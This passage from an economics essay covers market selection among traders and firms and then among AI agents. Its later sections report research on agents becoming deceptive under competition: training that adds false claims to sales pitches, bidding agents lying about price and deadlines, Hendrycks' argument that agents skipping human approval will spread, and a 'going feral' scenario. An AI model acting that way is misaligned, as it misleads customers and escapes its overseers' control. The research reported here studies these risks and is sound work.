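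A theorem about the limit holds whether a trader's relative wealth halves in a month or in three centuries, so to apply it to a single century we need to know how quickly bets settle and how much each one reveals about whose beliefs are more accurate. The trader who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60 percent of the time loses half their relative wealth in 34 tosses, or about a month at one toss a day. An AI agent that makes many quickly settled bets could lose its money to a better forecaster within days. If it is wrong about economic growth over decades, it could stay rich for longer than any stock exchange has existed.

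The formula also assumes that the same traders hold the same beliefs throughout, with no deaths, inheritances or newcomers. Over 312 years, any of these could easily matter more than a 1-point error.

The table below lists the condition that each main result drops.

| Condition dropped | What can happen | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors can wait for prices to recover | Noise traders earn more on average, though they may not survive | De Long and colleagues |
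| Traders consume along the way | Moderate optimists take all the wealth | Kogan and colleagues |
| Traders can bet on every event | An optimist saves more and drives out an accurate trader | Blume and Easley |
| Total consumption has fixed limits | A mistaken trader with different preferences dominates | Blume and Easley; Yan |
| One number controls caution and willingness to wait | Both types survive, or the less accurate one dominates | Borovička |
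| Information is free | Uninformed traders survive | Sciubba, as reported by Blume and Easley |

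## How strongly do real markets select, and do firms with costly aims die out?

The theorems describe where competition leads if it runs long enough under stated conditions. Measuring how strongly competition selects among real firms requires records of individual businesses over many years. Economists have had plenty of these since the 1990s, mostly for factories. If selection is strong, inefficient firms should close more often than efficient ones, and the inefficient firms that stay open should grow more slowly.

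### Large gaps within narrow industries

Economists usually compare firms by total factor productivity, a firm's output divided by a weighted combination of the labour, capital and materials it uses. Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) reports that in a typical narrowly defined manufacturing industry in the United States, the factory at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the factory at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found an average ratio of more than five.

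These productivity gaps are hard to reconcile with Enke's view that only firms close to the best possible position survive, but they are not entirely due to inefficiency. Total factor productivity is the output that measured inputs don't explain, so it also includes the effects of better machines, more skilled workers and reporting errors.

The reporting errors may be large. Before most researchers see the American data, the Census Bureau corrects odd answers and fills in missing ones. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, used the factories' original responses and found a much wider spread. By their measure, American industry appears to allocate its inputs about 5 times as efficiently in the cleaned data as in the raw data for 2002 and 2007, and about 50 times for 2012. If other countries clean their data less, some of the contrast with China and India comes from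 that difference in cleaning.

Syverson reports that 60 to 80 percent of a factory's productivity lead in one year typically remains in the next, so a lead halves in about one and a half to three years. An aim that costs a firm 1 percent every year is small compared with the productivity gaps in the data, but its cost doesn't fade. If 70 percent of a lead remains each year, a 20 percent lead adds up over time to about as much as a steady 1 percent lead kept for 67 years.

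### Which firms close

More productive firms are more likely to survive. Syverson calls this result almost invariant across countries, periods and industries. But for a long time researchers couldn't tell whether these firms survived because they produced more from the same inputs or because they charged higher prices, since most data record a factory's revenue, not its output.

Suppose two concrete plants each use inputs worth 100. One makes 110 tonnes and sells them at 0.95 per tonne, for 104.5. The other makes 100 tonnes, but it is the only plant in its district and sells them at 1.10 per tonne, for 110. The first plant is 10 percent more efficient, but it earns less, so it looks less productive in revenue data.

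Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Efficient producers charged lower prices, so revenue figures understated their advantage. With prices separated out, both efficiency and strong demand mattered more for survival than earlier work had suggested. Exit depends on profitability, and efficiency is only one source of it. A less efficient plant can outlast a more efficient one if its customers will pay more or have no other supplier.

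Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri found what looks like the opposite among new American firms. More productive firms survived more often, while relative profitability had no significant effect. The two results may be compatible, because many new firms make losses while they build up a business, so their recorded profit is a poor predictor of their prospects. In the same study, differences in fitness explained only a modest part of the variation in which firms closed.

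### Which firms grow

In the retained-earnings models, efficient firms win mainly by outgrowing the others. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on closures. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) examined manufacturing in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Industries became more productive mostly because firms improved, and less because better firms took market share from worse ones. In all four countries, they found only a weak link between a firm's productivity and its growth, although selection was stronger among small and medium-sized firms. Firms that had recently improved relative to their rivals grew faster than firms that had been ahead all along, but this effect was also small.

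Secchi (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, reports that efficient firms in Italy and France earned persistently higher profits, as the theory requires. But efficiency and profit were only weakly related to growth, "if at all". Owners may have taken the profits out, or they may have seen nothing worth expanding into. Nelson and Winter's mechanism works only if firms turn profits into capacity, which these firms mostly didn't do.

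A link that is weak over a few years can still matter over a century. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow by an average of 5 percent a year and half by 3 percent, while luck moves each firm's growth up or down by about 20 points a year. The difference between the two groups explains only a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in yearly growth, so a statistician could easily miss it. But after 100 years, the faster group is about seven times as large as the slower one. So although these studies are good evidence that selection is slow, they are much weaker evidence that it is absent.

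Selection through growth also seems to have weakened in the United States. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) examined why jobs now move between American businesses less than they used to. It found that employment had become less responsive to productivity, even though the shocks to individual businesses had become more varied, which by itself would have led more jobs to move. An earlier version (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018) estimated that after 2000 the response among young high-tech firms was about half its 1990s peak in manufacturing, and two thirds across the whole economy.

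If a productive young firm adds jobs 4 percent a year faster than its rival, it doubles its size relative to that rival in about 18 years. If the gap halves to 2 percent, doubling takes 35 years.

*Should-Read*, a note from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, objects that the years after 2000 include the Great Recession, while the earlier years include nothing like it. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the decline, since a credit crisis can stop good firms from hiring, but it doesn't show that the response was as strong as before.

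### Becker's argument about prejudice

A firm can be inefficient without intending to be, so discrimination by employers is a closer precedent for an aim that costs money. Gary Becker argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that anyone with a taste for discrimination must "either pay or forfeit income for this privilege".

Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (1998), in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, set out a version of the model that Kenneth Arrow developed. An employer who dislikes hiring women maximises

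profit − d × F/M

where F and M are the numbers of women and men in the firm and d is the strength of the dislike. Suppose d is 100,000 and the firm has 50 men and 25 women. The owner will take on another woman only if she brings in at least 2,000 more than her wage, but will take on another man even if he brings in 1,000 less than his.

If enough employers are prejudiced against women, women's wages fall below the value of their work. An employer without the prejudice can then hire women, produce the same goods for less and undercut the others. Arrow concluded in 1973 that "only the least discriminatory firms survive" (quoted in Pager, 2016, *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*).

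As in Alchian's race, a firm's survival here depends on how it compares with its competitors, so if every employer in a trade is equally prejudiced, none of them is at a disadvantage. For competition to drive prejudiced firms out of a perfectly competitive market, Becker argued, there must be enough unprejudiced employers to serve all the customers. If the established firms have market power but newcomers can enter, a single unprejudiced newcomer is enough, as long as its costs per unit don't rise as it expands. If nobody can enter, an unprejudiced buyer can still make money by taking over a prejudiced owner's firm and changing whom it hires.

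Hellerstein and colleagues complain that people who cite Becker tend to gloss over these conditions. When the conditions fail, an owner can keep paying for a taste for a long time. Suppose a firm has a local monopoly and could earn 50 a year more than it needs to stay in business, a surplus economists call a rent. A prejudice that costs 20 a year still leaves the owner with 30, and nothing forces them to give up the prejudice. An owner without a rent can do the same by accepting a lower return on their own capital, say 3 percent where others get 5. That firm will grow more slowly, but it can stay open as long as it doesn't need outside investors.

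Becker also noticed that an owner who dislikes one group is easier to buy out than an owner who favours another. Suppose a firm could earn 100 a year for somebody who cares only about money. A prejudiced owner who hires only men earns 80, so a buyer can offer the equivalent of 90 a year and both are better off. Another owner also earns 80 but hires relatives, and gets pleasure from it worth another 30. The firm is worth 110 a year to this owner, so no buyer who wants only the profit can offer enough. Becker concluded that takeovers won't remove such owners, whom he called nepotistic, although competition for customers still might.

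Someone who runs a firm to serve people is more like the nepotist. They might still sell if they care only that those people are helped, no matter who helps them. With 100 a year from the sale, they could spend 20 on the same people and be no worse off than before. If the money would do more good outside the firm, selling is the better choice.

### Do prejudiced employers lose?

Hellerstein and colleagues tested Becker's argument on 3,089 American manufacturing plants. They matched workers' answers in the 1990 population census to their plants to find the share of women in each workforce, then compared that share with the plant's profit as a share of sales. If women are paid less than their work is worth, plants that employ more of them should be more profitable. Becker's argument also implies that this difference should appear mainly where firms have market power, because elsewhere competition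 should already have driven out prejudiced owners.

Among the quarter of plants with the largest shares of their industry's sales, those with a 10 percentage point higher share of women in their workforce had a profit rate about 1.6 points higher, a difference equal to 5.9 percent of the group's average rate. There was no clear relationship in the other three quarters of plants.

The effect is suspiciously large. Women in the data earned about 30 percent less than men, and even if discrimination explained that whole gap, Hellerstein and colleagues' rough calculation implies a rise in profit of only 2.3 percent. They also infer prejudice from who works at a plant, without observing hiring decisions. Something else about the plants that employ many women may explain part of the profit, although the result remained when they allowed for workers' age, race, education and occupation.

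Among the 605 large-share plants that kept the same owner from 1990 to 1995, those with more women did not grow faster in sales or employment. Plants with fewer women changed hands slightly more often, as Becker would expect, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Five years is a short period, as Hellerstein and colleagues acknowledge, and their estimates are imprecise. If women's share of a plant's workforce is 10 percentage points higher, the estimates are consistent with sales growth over the whole period anywhere from about 4.6 points lower to 3.9 points higher. Even at the top of that range, a plant would take roughly a century to double in size relative to another. The study therefore rules out prejudiced owners quickly losing market share, but it could not have detected losses at the pace that other studies of selection suggest.

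Pager measured prejudice more directly. In 2004 she and her colleagues sent teams of three young men, one black, one white and one Latino, to apply in person for jobs at 170 businesses in New York City. The men were similar in age, appearance and manner, and had matched fictitious résumés. White applicants got a callback or an offer 31 percent of the time, Latino applicants 25 percent and black applicants 15 percent.

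Six years later, after the financial crisis, Pager checked which of the businesses were still open. She could trace 139 of them in a commercial database. Of the 33 that had treated the black applicant worse than the others, 36 percent had closed, compared with 17 percent of the rest. Allowing for firm size, sales and industry barely changed the result.

Of the 33 employers who discriminated, 12 closed, compared with 18 of the other 106. Their odds of closing were 2.8 times as high, but with so few firms, the true figure could plausibly be anything from 1.2 to almost 7. If two of those 12 had stayed open, the difference would no longer have passed the usual test of statistical significance. One visit by three applicants is also a rough way to classify an employer, because a firm that rejected all three would appear to treat them equally even if its owner was prejudiced.

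Pager doubts that the cost of discrimination closed these firms. Employers often told interviewers that they hired on a "gut feeling", and someone who hires that way may also borrow and invest that way. Her finding supports the claim that employers who discriminate are more likely to fail, which is weaker than Becker's claim that discriminating makes them fail.

IndustryWeek's *Companies That Discriminate Fail (Eventually)* reports a similar pattern from a 2014 study by Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner, in which companies with fewer women than their industry's average had lower survival rates. Even if every company that discriminates eventually fails, discrimination can persist because new prejudiced employers keep opening businesses, just as new noise traders keep arriving in financial markets.

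### Nonprofits that drive out leaner rivals

An employer's prejudice usually does nothing for customers or suppliers, so nonprofit hospitals and nursing homes are a better comparison for firms that want to serve people. Many of these nonprofits have competed with for-profit firms for decades. A nonprofit can earn a surplus but cannot legally pay it out to owners.

Philipson and Lakdawalla (2001), in *Medical Care Output and Productivity in the Nonprofit Sector*, ask why nonprofits dominate the American hospital industry even though they tend to use more staff and materials than for-profit firms for the same output. Competition should normally make firms with higher costs shrink or close, but nonprofits also tend to be larger than for-profit firms.

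In Philipson and Lakdawalla's model, some firms are backed by people who value output for its own sake. Suppose a nursing home is most efficient when it provides 100 days of care, at a cost of 100 per day, and each extra day costs 1 more than the one before. A profit maximiser will not stay in business if the price is below 100, but a donor who thinks each day of care is worth 10 in itself will stay at a price of 90.

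If there are too few such donors to serve everybody, for-profit homes fill the gap and the price stays at 100. The nonprofits treat each day as worth 110, so they expand until an extra day costs them that much. If there are enough donors to serve the whole market, they bid the price down to 90 and every for-profit home leaves.

| | Few donors | Many donors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a day of care | 100 | 90 |
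| Days of care at each nonprofit | 110 | 100 |
| Each nonprofit's loss before tax breaks | 50 | 1,000 |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 0.5 percent | 11 percent |
| For-profit homes in the market | Yes | No |

When donors are few, the nonprofits survive because a moderate preference for output costs them very little. The same aim is expensive when donors are many. The nonprofits then hold the whole market, but only because donors cover a loss of 11 percent of revenue every year. Philipson and Lakdawalla point out that most American universities work like this, since tuition doesn't cover the salaries of the teaching staff.

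Their data fit the idea that nonprofits spend more on care. In a 1995 survey of about 1,200 American nursing homes, nonprofit homes had about 30 percent more registered nurses, 23 percent more nurses' aides and 25 percent more staff overall than for-profit homes of the same size. They cite similar findings for hospitals between 1969 and 1975, when nonprofits had roughly 25 percent more registered nurses per bed.

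Extra staff could also be a sign of waste. According to an older theory, nonprofits are wasteful because nobody gets to keep the money they save. Philipson and Lakdawalla reply that founders would hardly choose nonprofit status if it defeated their purposes, and that donors have as much reason as investors to watch how their money is spent. Those are good arguments against the claim that nonprofits must be wasteful, but we can't tell from the number of nurses whether patients needed the extra ones.

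The model also explains little about why nonprofits are common in some industries and not others. For-profit firms ran about two thirds of the nursing homes in the 1995 survey, while nonprofits dominated hospitals. The model can fit both facts if people willing to lose money on hospitals are common and people willing to lose money on nursing homes are rare, but it gives no reason for the difference. Malani, Philipson and David, in *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector*, concede that economists have no accepted theory of how nonprofits behave.

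### Who covers the cost

Philipson and Lakdawalla note that private donations make up only a small share of capital in many American health care industries. Tax breaks probably matter more there. Nonprofits pay less tax on income, property and employee benefits, so the public covers part of their higher costs.

Owners can also fund a firm's costly aims by forgoing a return. Because a nonprofit pays no dividends, it can outgrow a more profitable company that does, but it cannot sell shares when it wants to expand quickly. Similarly, if the owners of a human-serving AI agent wanted no return, the agent could spend on people what its rivals pay out in dividends and still keep pace with them.

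Lakdawalla and Philipson (1998), in *Nonprofit Production and Competition*, argue that nonprofits should make up a larger share of an industry when competition is tougher. If competition has already removed the profits, a founder who chooses nonprofit status gives up almost nothing and gets the tax breaks. Data on long-term care in American states from 1989 to 1994 gave some support to their predictions. In a later version of the theory, *The nonprofit sector and industry performance*, Lakdawalla and Philipson (2006) conclude that nonprofits have a competitive advantage over for-profit firms.

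Customers may also pay more to a firm that restricts its own profit. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) built a model in which nonprofits exist without any tax benefit, because customers cannot enforce a contract for good quality. Suppose a nursing home could save 10 a day by skimping in ways families don't see, but its manager would bear guilt and risk equivalent to losing 6. An owner who can keep the 10 will skimp. A nonprofit manager can only spend it on something like a nicer office, which might be worth 4 to them, so they won't. Families who understand this should be willing to pay more for the nonprofit, so its restriction on profit earns money in the same way as a visible commitment does in a duopoly.

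The evidence on prices does not favour this explanation. Philipson and Lakdawalla report that nonprofit and for-profit care tends to sell at the same price once researchers adjust for quality and quantity. Trust could still bring nonprofits more customers at that price, but it doesn't seem to let them charge more.

Nonprofits may also narrow the cost gap by changing how their rivals behave. *Competitive spillovers across nonprofit and profit nursing homes* found that for-profit homes provide better care where nonprofits have a larger share of the market. If better care raises the for-profit homes' costs, they have less room to undercut the nonprofits.

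A surviving nonprofit need not have a costly aim. In *Better Together*, Dalton and Bradford (2018) studied American hospices. Nonprofit hospices receive donations after care has ended, so they can gain from patients whom for-profit hospices would find less attractive. The paper shows that the two kinds can then share a market and serve different patients, even if both aim only to make money.

The two explanations of survival lead to different predictions for when outside support changes. A firm whose aim costs it little should be barely affected, while one that depends on a subsidy should lose ground. The American home-care industry went through something close to such a change. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is This as Good as It Gets?* (2014) recounts that for-profit home-health agencies could not receive money from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, until 1980.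 For-profit firms have since grown in home care, nursing homes and hospices. Part of the nonprofits' earlier position evidently came from a rule that kept rivals from selling to the largest customer. The comparison is imperfect because nonprofits kept their own access to Medicare money and Medicare later changed how it paid for care.

Germany has seen a similar shift. Grant, Kesternich and Van Biesebroeck, in *Entry Decisions and Asymmetric Competition between Nonprofit and For-Profit Homes*, report that nonprofits once dominated long-term care there, but for-profit firms made up a disproportionate share of recent entrants. Using records of every care facility in the country, they estimated how much each home discourages others from opening nearby. Homes competed much more strongly with homes of their own type than with those of the other type, which suggests that families see the two as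 offering different things. German nonprofits may therefore survive partly because they face less direct competition from for-profit homes than a count of rivals would suggest.

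## What does competition among AI agents reward?

A nonprofit nursing home survives if donors, taxpayers or families cover the cost of pursuing its aims. An AI agent that serves people also needs someone to pay its costs, but an owner can copy a successful agent in seconds and change its aims by editing its instructions. New types of agent can therefore appear and spread much faster than new types of firm. Researchers disagree about whether the types that spread will be good for people.

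### The argument that selfish agents will spread

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour AI over humans, and selfish AI agents over those that serve people. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread at the expense of others, even if the agent has no selfish motive. His first premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, with altruism appearing only in special circumstances, such as among relatives. His second is that natural selection may come to dominate the development of AI, because competition weakens developers' efforts to control what they build.

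Hendrycks supported the second premise with three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. They match the variation, inheritance and differential growth of market selection. According to *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply by Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three because there are many AI systems, developers carry features over from one system to the next, and some systems do better than others.

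The competitive pressure comes from the companies and governments that use AI. An agent that doesn't wait for approval works faster, so an owner who insists on approving every decision falls behind. An agent willing to deceive customers when it can get away with it has options that a scrupulous agent lacks. Hendrycks expects owners to adopt whatever works best against their rivals, and he thinks those agents will tend to be "deceptive" and "power-seeking" and to "follow weak moral constraints". He also points out that developers have already moved from programs whose rules people could read to neural networks that perform better but are much harder to understand.

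This is Becker's argument about prejudiced employers, applied to kindness, and it has the same weak points. It fails if an owner's scruple costs nothing or if customers refuse to deal with an owner who lacks it.

### Breeders and buyers

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but those conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Dogs also meet them, and people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and have killed dogs that attacked people or prevented those dogs from breeding. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are domesticated in this sense because people decide which ones to develop and release, so the traits that spread will be the ones those people want.

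Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce standards. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. The two concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well. They compare AI developers to plant breeders who knew nothing about the molecular basis of heredity and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

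A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous. An army might breed AI systems to kill, as some people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also agree with part of Hendrycks' argument. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing power, they could become selfish and dominant, which would be a grave danger. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral".

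In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a March 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen looks at the same process from the customer's side. If a model pleases its customers, they buy the next version, and the revenue funds more of whatever they liked. This favours useful models, but also sycophantic ones, which flatter people or tell them what they want to hear. Cowen considers these pressures relatively benign, except when the buyers are militaries, which will pay for models that are good at killing and follow orders. Even there, he thinks the real risk comes from the people giving the orders.

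The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. The abstract of their 2026 paper, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, where humans define success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objection that anyone can cheaply copy and modify a freely available model. Even if its developer selected for docility, platforms that use it may select for engagement or for getting past filters. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three want humans to have complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce.

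Boudry replies that thousands of separate breeders also produced the many kinds of dogs and crops. He says a model tuned to keep people hooked serves the purposes of whoever tuned it, just as an addictive cigarette serves a tobacco company's. He is right that this is not blind selection, but the cigarette example also shows that people who know exactly what sells can produce something that kills their customers.

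Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. The two sides mostly agree on that. They differ about who will choose the agents, what those people can see and what they will pay for. Hendrycks imagines owners who want results and don't look closely at how an agent gets them. Boudry and Cowen imagine customers, companies and regulators who notice bad behaviour and stop using the systems responsible.

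One sale can involve both kinds of chooser. An insurance company picks a sales agent by how many policies the agent sells, while the people who buy them may only learn years later what the policies don't cover. AI systems may also do some of the choosing. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes have modelled machines that steer production towards making more of their own kind.

### A market that changed its agents without telling them anything

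*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) tests what happens when a market pays for only one trait. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each round, all the agents had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

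An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer cost it 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote.

When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers replaced it. To make the new agent, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The model had no information about the market when it rewrote the prompt. The agents had no information about how they earned money or whether their answers were right, and no memory of earlier rounds. Like Alchian's travellers, they could not adapt, so only the make-up of the population could change.

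Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran ten neutral populations with no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and altered copies of other randomly chosen agents replaced them. The neutral runs show how repeated rewriting changes the prompts without selection.

| | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens in round 1 | Tokens in round 25 | Founding prompts with descendants at the end |
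| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine for each error | 37 percent | 94 percent | 312 | 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for each token | 37 percent | 10 percent | 309 | 160 | 1.3 |
| No payments | 38 percent | 67 percent | 310 | 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nothing in it rewarded errors. At first, the average agent wrote 309 tokens a round, so it lost 209 units each round and could last about five rounds. Agents that wrote less survived longer and left more copies, and by the final rounds prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". But the model ran with extended thinking switched off, so it usually needed to write out its working to multiply five-digit numbers correctly. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82.

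Agents in the market that charged for tokens also became less efficient at using them. They wrote about 835 tokens for each correct answer at the start and about 1,600 by the end, when agents in the market that fined errors wrote about 470.

The rise in accuracy is harder to interpret because accuracy also rose in the neutral runs, from 38 to 67 percent. This may be because a model asked to vary a set of instructions tends to make them more elaborate. With only ten runs and a correction for the number of tests, the rise in the neutral runs could be chance (p = 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05). If it is real, rewriting alone could explain about half the improvement in the market that fined errors. That market finished with higher accuracy than the neutral runs, though the evidence for the difference is modest (p = 0.04), and it did not clearly use more tokens. The evidence for the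 collapse in the token market is much stronger. The collapse went against any drift towards longer prompts, and the market ended 57 percentage points below the neutral runs (p = 0.005).

Selection was also harsher in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, all 20 agents at the end descended from a single founding prompt. An agent had to write no more than 100 tokens to break even, but in the last round the average agent still wrote 160 and lost 60 units. Agents therefore kept going bankrupt, and the successful ones were those that did so more slowly than the others.

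In the market that fined errors, an agent broke even if it got 80 percent of its answers right. Once most agents could do this, few went bankrupt, so few places opened for new copies. Selection stalls in the same way in Garcia Gojon's model of two firms.

Most real buyers care about both cost and quality. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both, and their results allow a rough estimate of how it would work. At the end of the trials, the average agent in the other market used 283 more tokens per answer than the average agent in the token market and made 84 fewer errors per 100 answers. If tokens cost 1 unit each, the extra tokens are worth buying when an error costs more than about 337 units. If agents were fined 500 units for each error the buyer finds, the buyer would have to check about two thirds of the answers to bring the average fine per error up to that level.

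A link between two traits can also benefit people. Where errors cost money, the prompts came to include instructions for clear, step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning would help a customer check an answer, although the market paid nothing for clarity.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when an audience chooses between messages it can read but cannot check. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, by contrast, nobody read the answers. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personal histories, said which they preferred.

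El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience had chosen. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. Afterwards they used a larger model, GPT-4o, to look for harmful content, including claims that the original product description, biography or news article did not support. The table gives results for the second method. If training had no effect, the model would win 50 percent of contests against the untrained version.

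| Model and task | Contests won against its untrained self | Messages with false or misleading claims, before | Messages with false or misleading claims, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5 percent | 0.9 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Llama, sales | 55.9 percent | 2.3 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0 percent | 5.7 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Llama, elections | 54.9 percent | 5.1 percent | 6.4 percent |
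| Qwen, social media | 57.5 percent | 1.7 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Llama, social media | 52.4 percent | 7.8 percent | 5.5 percent |

Such claims became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One pitch for a watch case advertised its soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. The abstract makes the trade-off look steeper than the table does. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods. The 14 percent is also a relative increase, equal to about one extra misleading pitch in 300.

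These extra claims can explain only a little of the models' success. If each additional misleading pitch from Llama won a contest it otherwise had an even chance of winning, Llama's win rate would rise by 0.16 percentage points, out of a gain of 5.9. For Qwen on social media, the same calculation explains 1.6 points out of 7.5. So unless GPT-4o missed most of the false claims, the models won mainly for other reasons, and falsehood accompanied a more persuasive style much as inaccuracy accompanied brevity. In that case, a seller who removed the false claims would lose few customers.

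El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, so its persuasive style works on humans too. The test doesn't show whether people liked the false claims, or what they would have done after learning that a watch case described as silicone was made of something else.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of personal histories. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased again, but disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

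El and Zou train a model only on the messages that win. If a false claim helps a message win, the next version of the model learns to write more like that message, even if the model has no wish to deceive. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model in use has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. That argument doesn't apply to a model trained in El and Zou's way.

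The company that supplies a model can also limit what customers train it to do. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's own service, it rejected their election material. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media. Misleading sales pitches may be illegal in the United States, but sellers are penalized only if somebody notices and takes action.

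### Agents that bid for contracts

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a stronger reason to lie. In one of its 50 scenarios, a clothing brand wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but would charge $6,500. An honest bid from either would break one of the client's conditions. GPT-4o played the client, which saw only what the bidders wrote. It also played an auditor, which compared those statements with the bidders' true prices and abilities.

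After a five-turn session, an agent reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its instructions once. When the original instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns containing a false claim rose from 64 to 78 percent. The other five models also won more often and made false claims in more of their turns.

The agents were deceptive from the start, although the paper's subtitle is "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins". Before any revision, every model made false claims in at least 84 percent of its sessions and won no more than 10 percent of its contests. Revision made the bids both more persuasive and more deceptive, so we cannot tell from the higher win rates whether persuasiveness or deception mattered. Both bidders' early win rates were so low that most contests must have ended with no winner. Part of the later rise may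 therefore come from bids that began to satisfy the client, rather than from bids that beat a better rival.

Ying and colleagues also advised some agents to win without lying. With this advice, Google's Gemini won every contest in a smaller test of ten scenarios, but the auditor still found false claims in roughly 40 percent of its turns. In nine new scenarios, Gemini and Qwen agents that had been encouraged to deceive won every time, while Qwen agents advised not to lie won two thirds of the time. This is some evidence that deceptive strategies transfer better to new tasks, though the gap is only about three contests.

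The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but the experiment only had one agent revise its instructions once. It did not test whether deception would persist in a population when newcomers tried other strategies. The client never finds out that the website was late, so a bidder cannot lose future work by lying. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their arena may not capture long-term reputation, which Boudry and Friederich think keeps airlines careful.

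### How far the results carry

These experiments are strong evidence that competition can push AI agents towards behaviour nobody asked for, even if the agents have no selfish motive. They are weak evidence of how fast this would happen elsewhere. Pilgrim and colleagues chose rules under which a typical agent started out about five rounds from bankruptcy, and a population of 20 in the token market had nearly 50 replacements in 25 rounds. Among real manufacturers, selection through growth is much weaker. Software may change faster than factories, but a company can keep a poor AI agent for years if replacing it is a nuisance or if nobody measures its mistakes.

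None of the agents gave anything away, either. Accuracy and honesty are part of what customers are paying for, or think they are, but an AI agent that serves people may also spend money on people who are not its customers. Pilgrim and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how such an agent would do. An average agent at the end of the token market, starting with 1,000 units and losing 60 a round, would go bankrupt in round 17. If it also gave 20 units a round to people outside the market, it would go bankrupt in round 13.

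In the market that fined errors, the average agent finished with a profit of 70 units a round, so it could make the same gift and stay in business. It would probably not be among the five most profitable agents, whose prompts the market copies, so its type would be unlikely to spread. But bankruptcies were rare by then, so copies of its rivals would replace few agents.

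## Does it matter for survival what an agent wants?

In the simulated token market, giving money away makes an agent go bankrupt sooner, whatever the money is spent on. Blume and Easley proved a similar result for complete markets, where traders can bet on every event. If total consumption stays within fixed limits, patience and accuracy decide who survives. In *The Market Organism*, they call payoff functions, which describe how much a trader values consumption, "irrelevant to survival".

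To apply the survival index to AI agents, we need a counterpart for each of its terms.

| In the model | For an AI agent |
| --- | --- |
| Consumption | Anything it uses up for its own aims, including gifts to people |
| Saving | Computing power, new copies of itself, shares or cash that it holds for later |
| Discount factor | With logarithmic utility, the fraction of its wealth that it keeps invested each period |
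| Beliefs | The forecasts behind its bets and purchases |

Donating to a hospital and filling a warehouse with paperclips both count as consumption in the model. So the model gives no reason to expect agents that care about people to die out, unless they spend faster or forecast worse than their rivals.

### Copying an opponent's strategy

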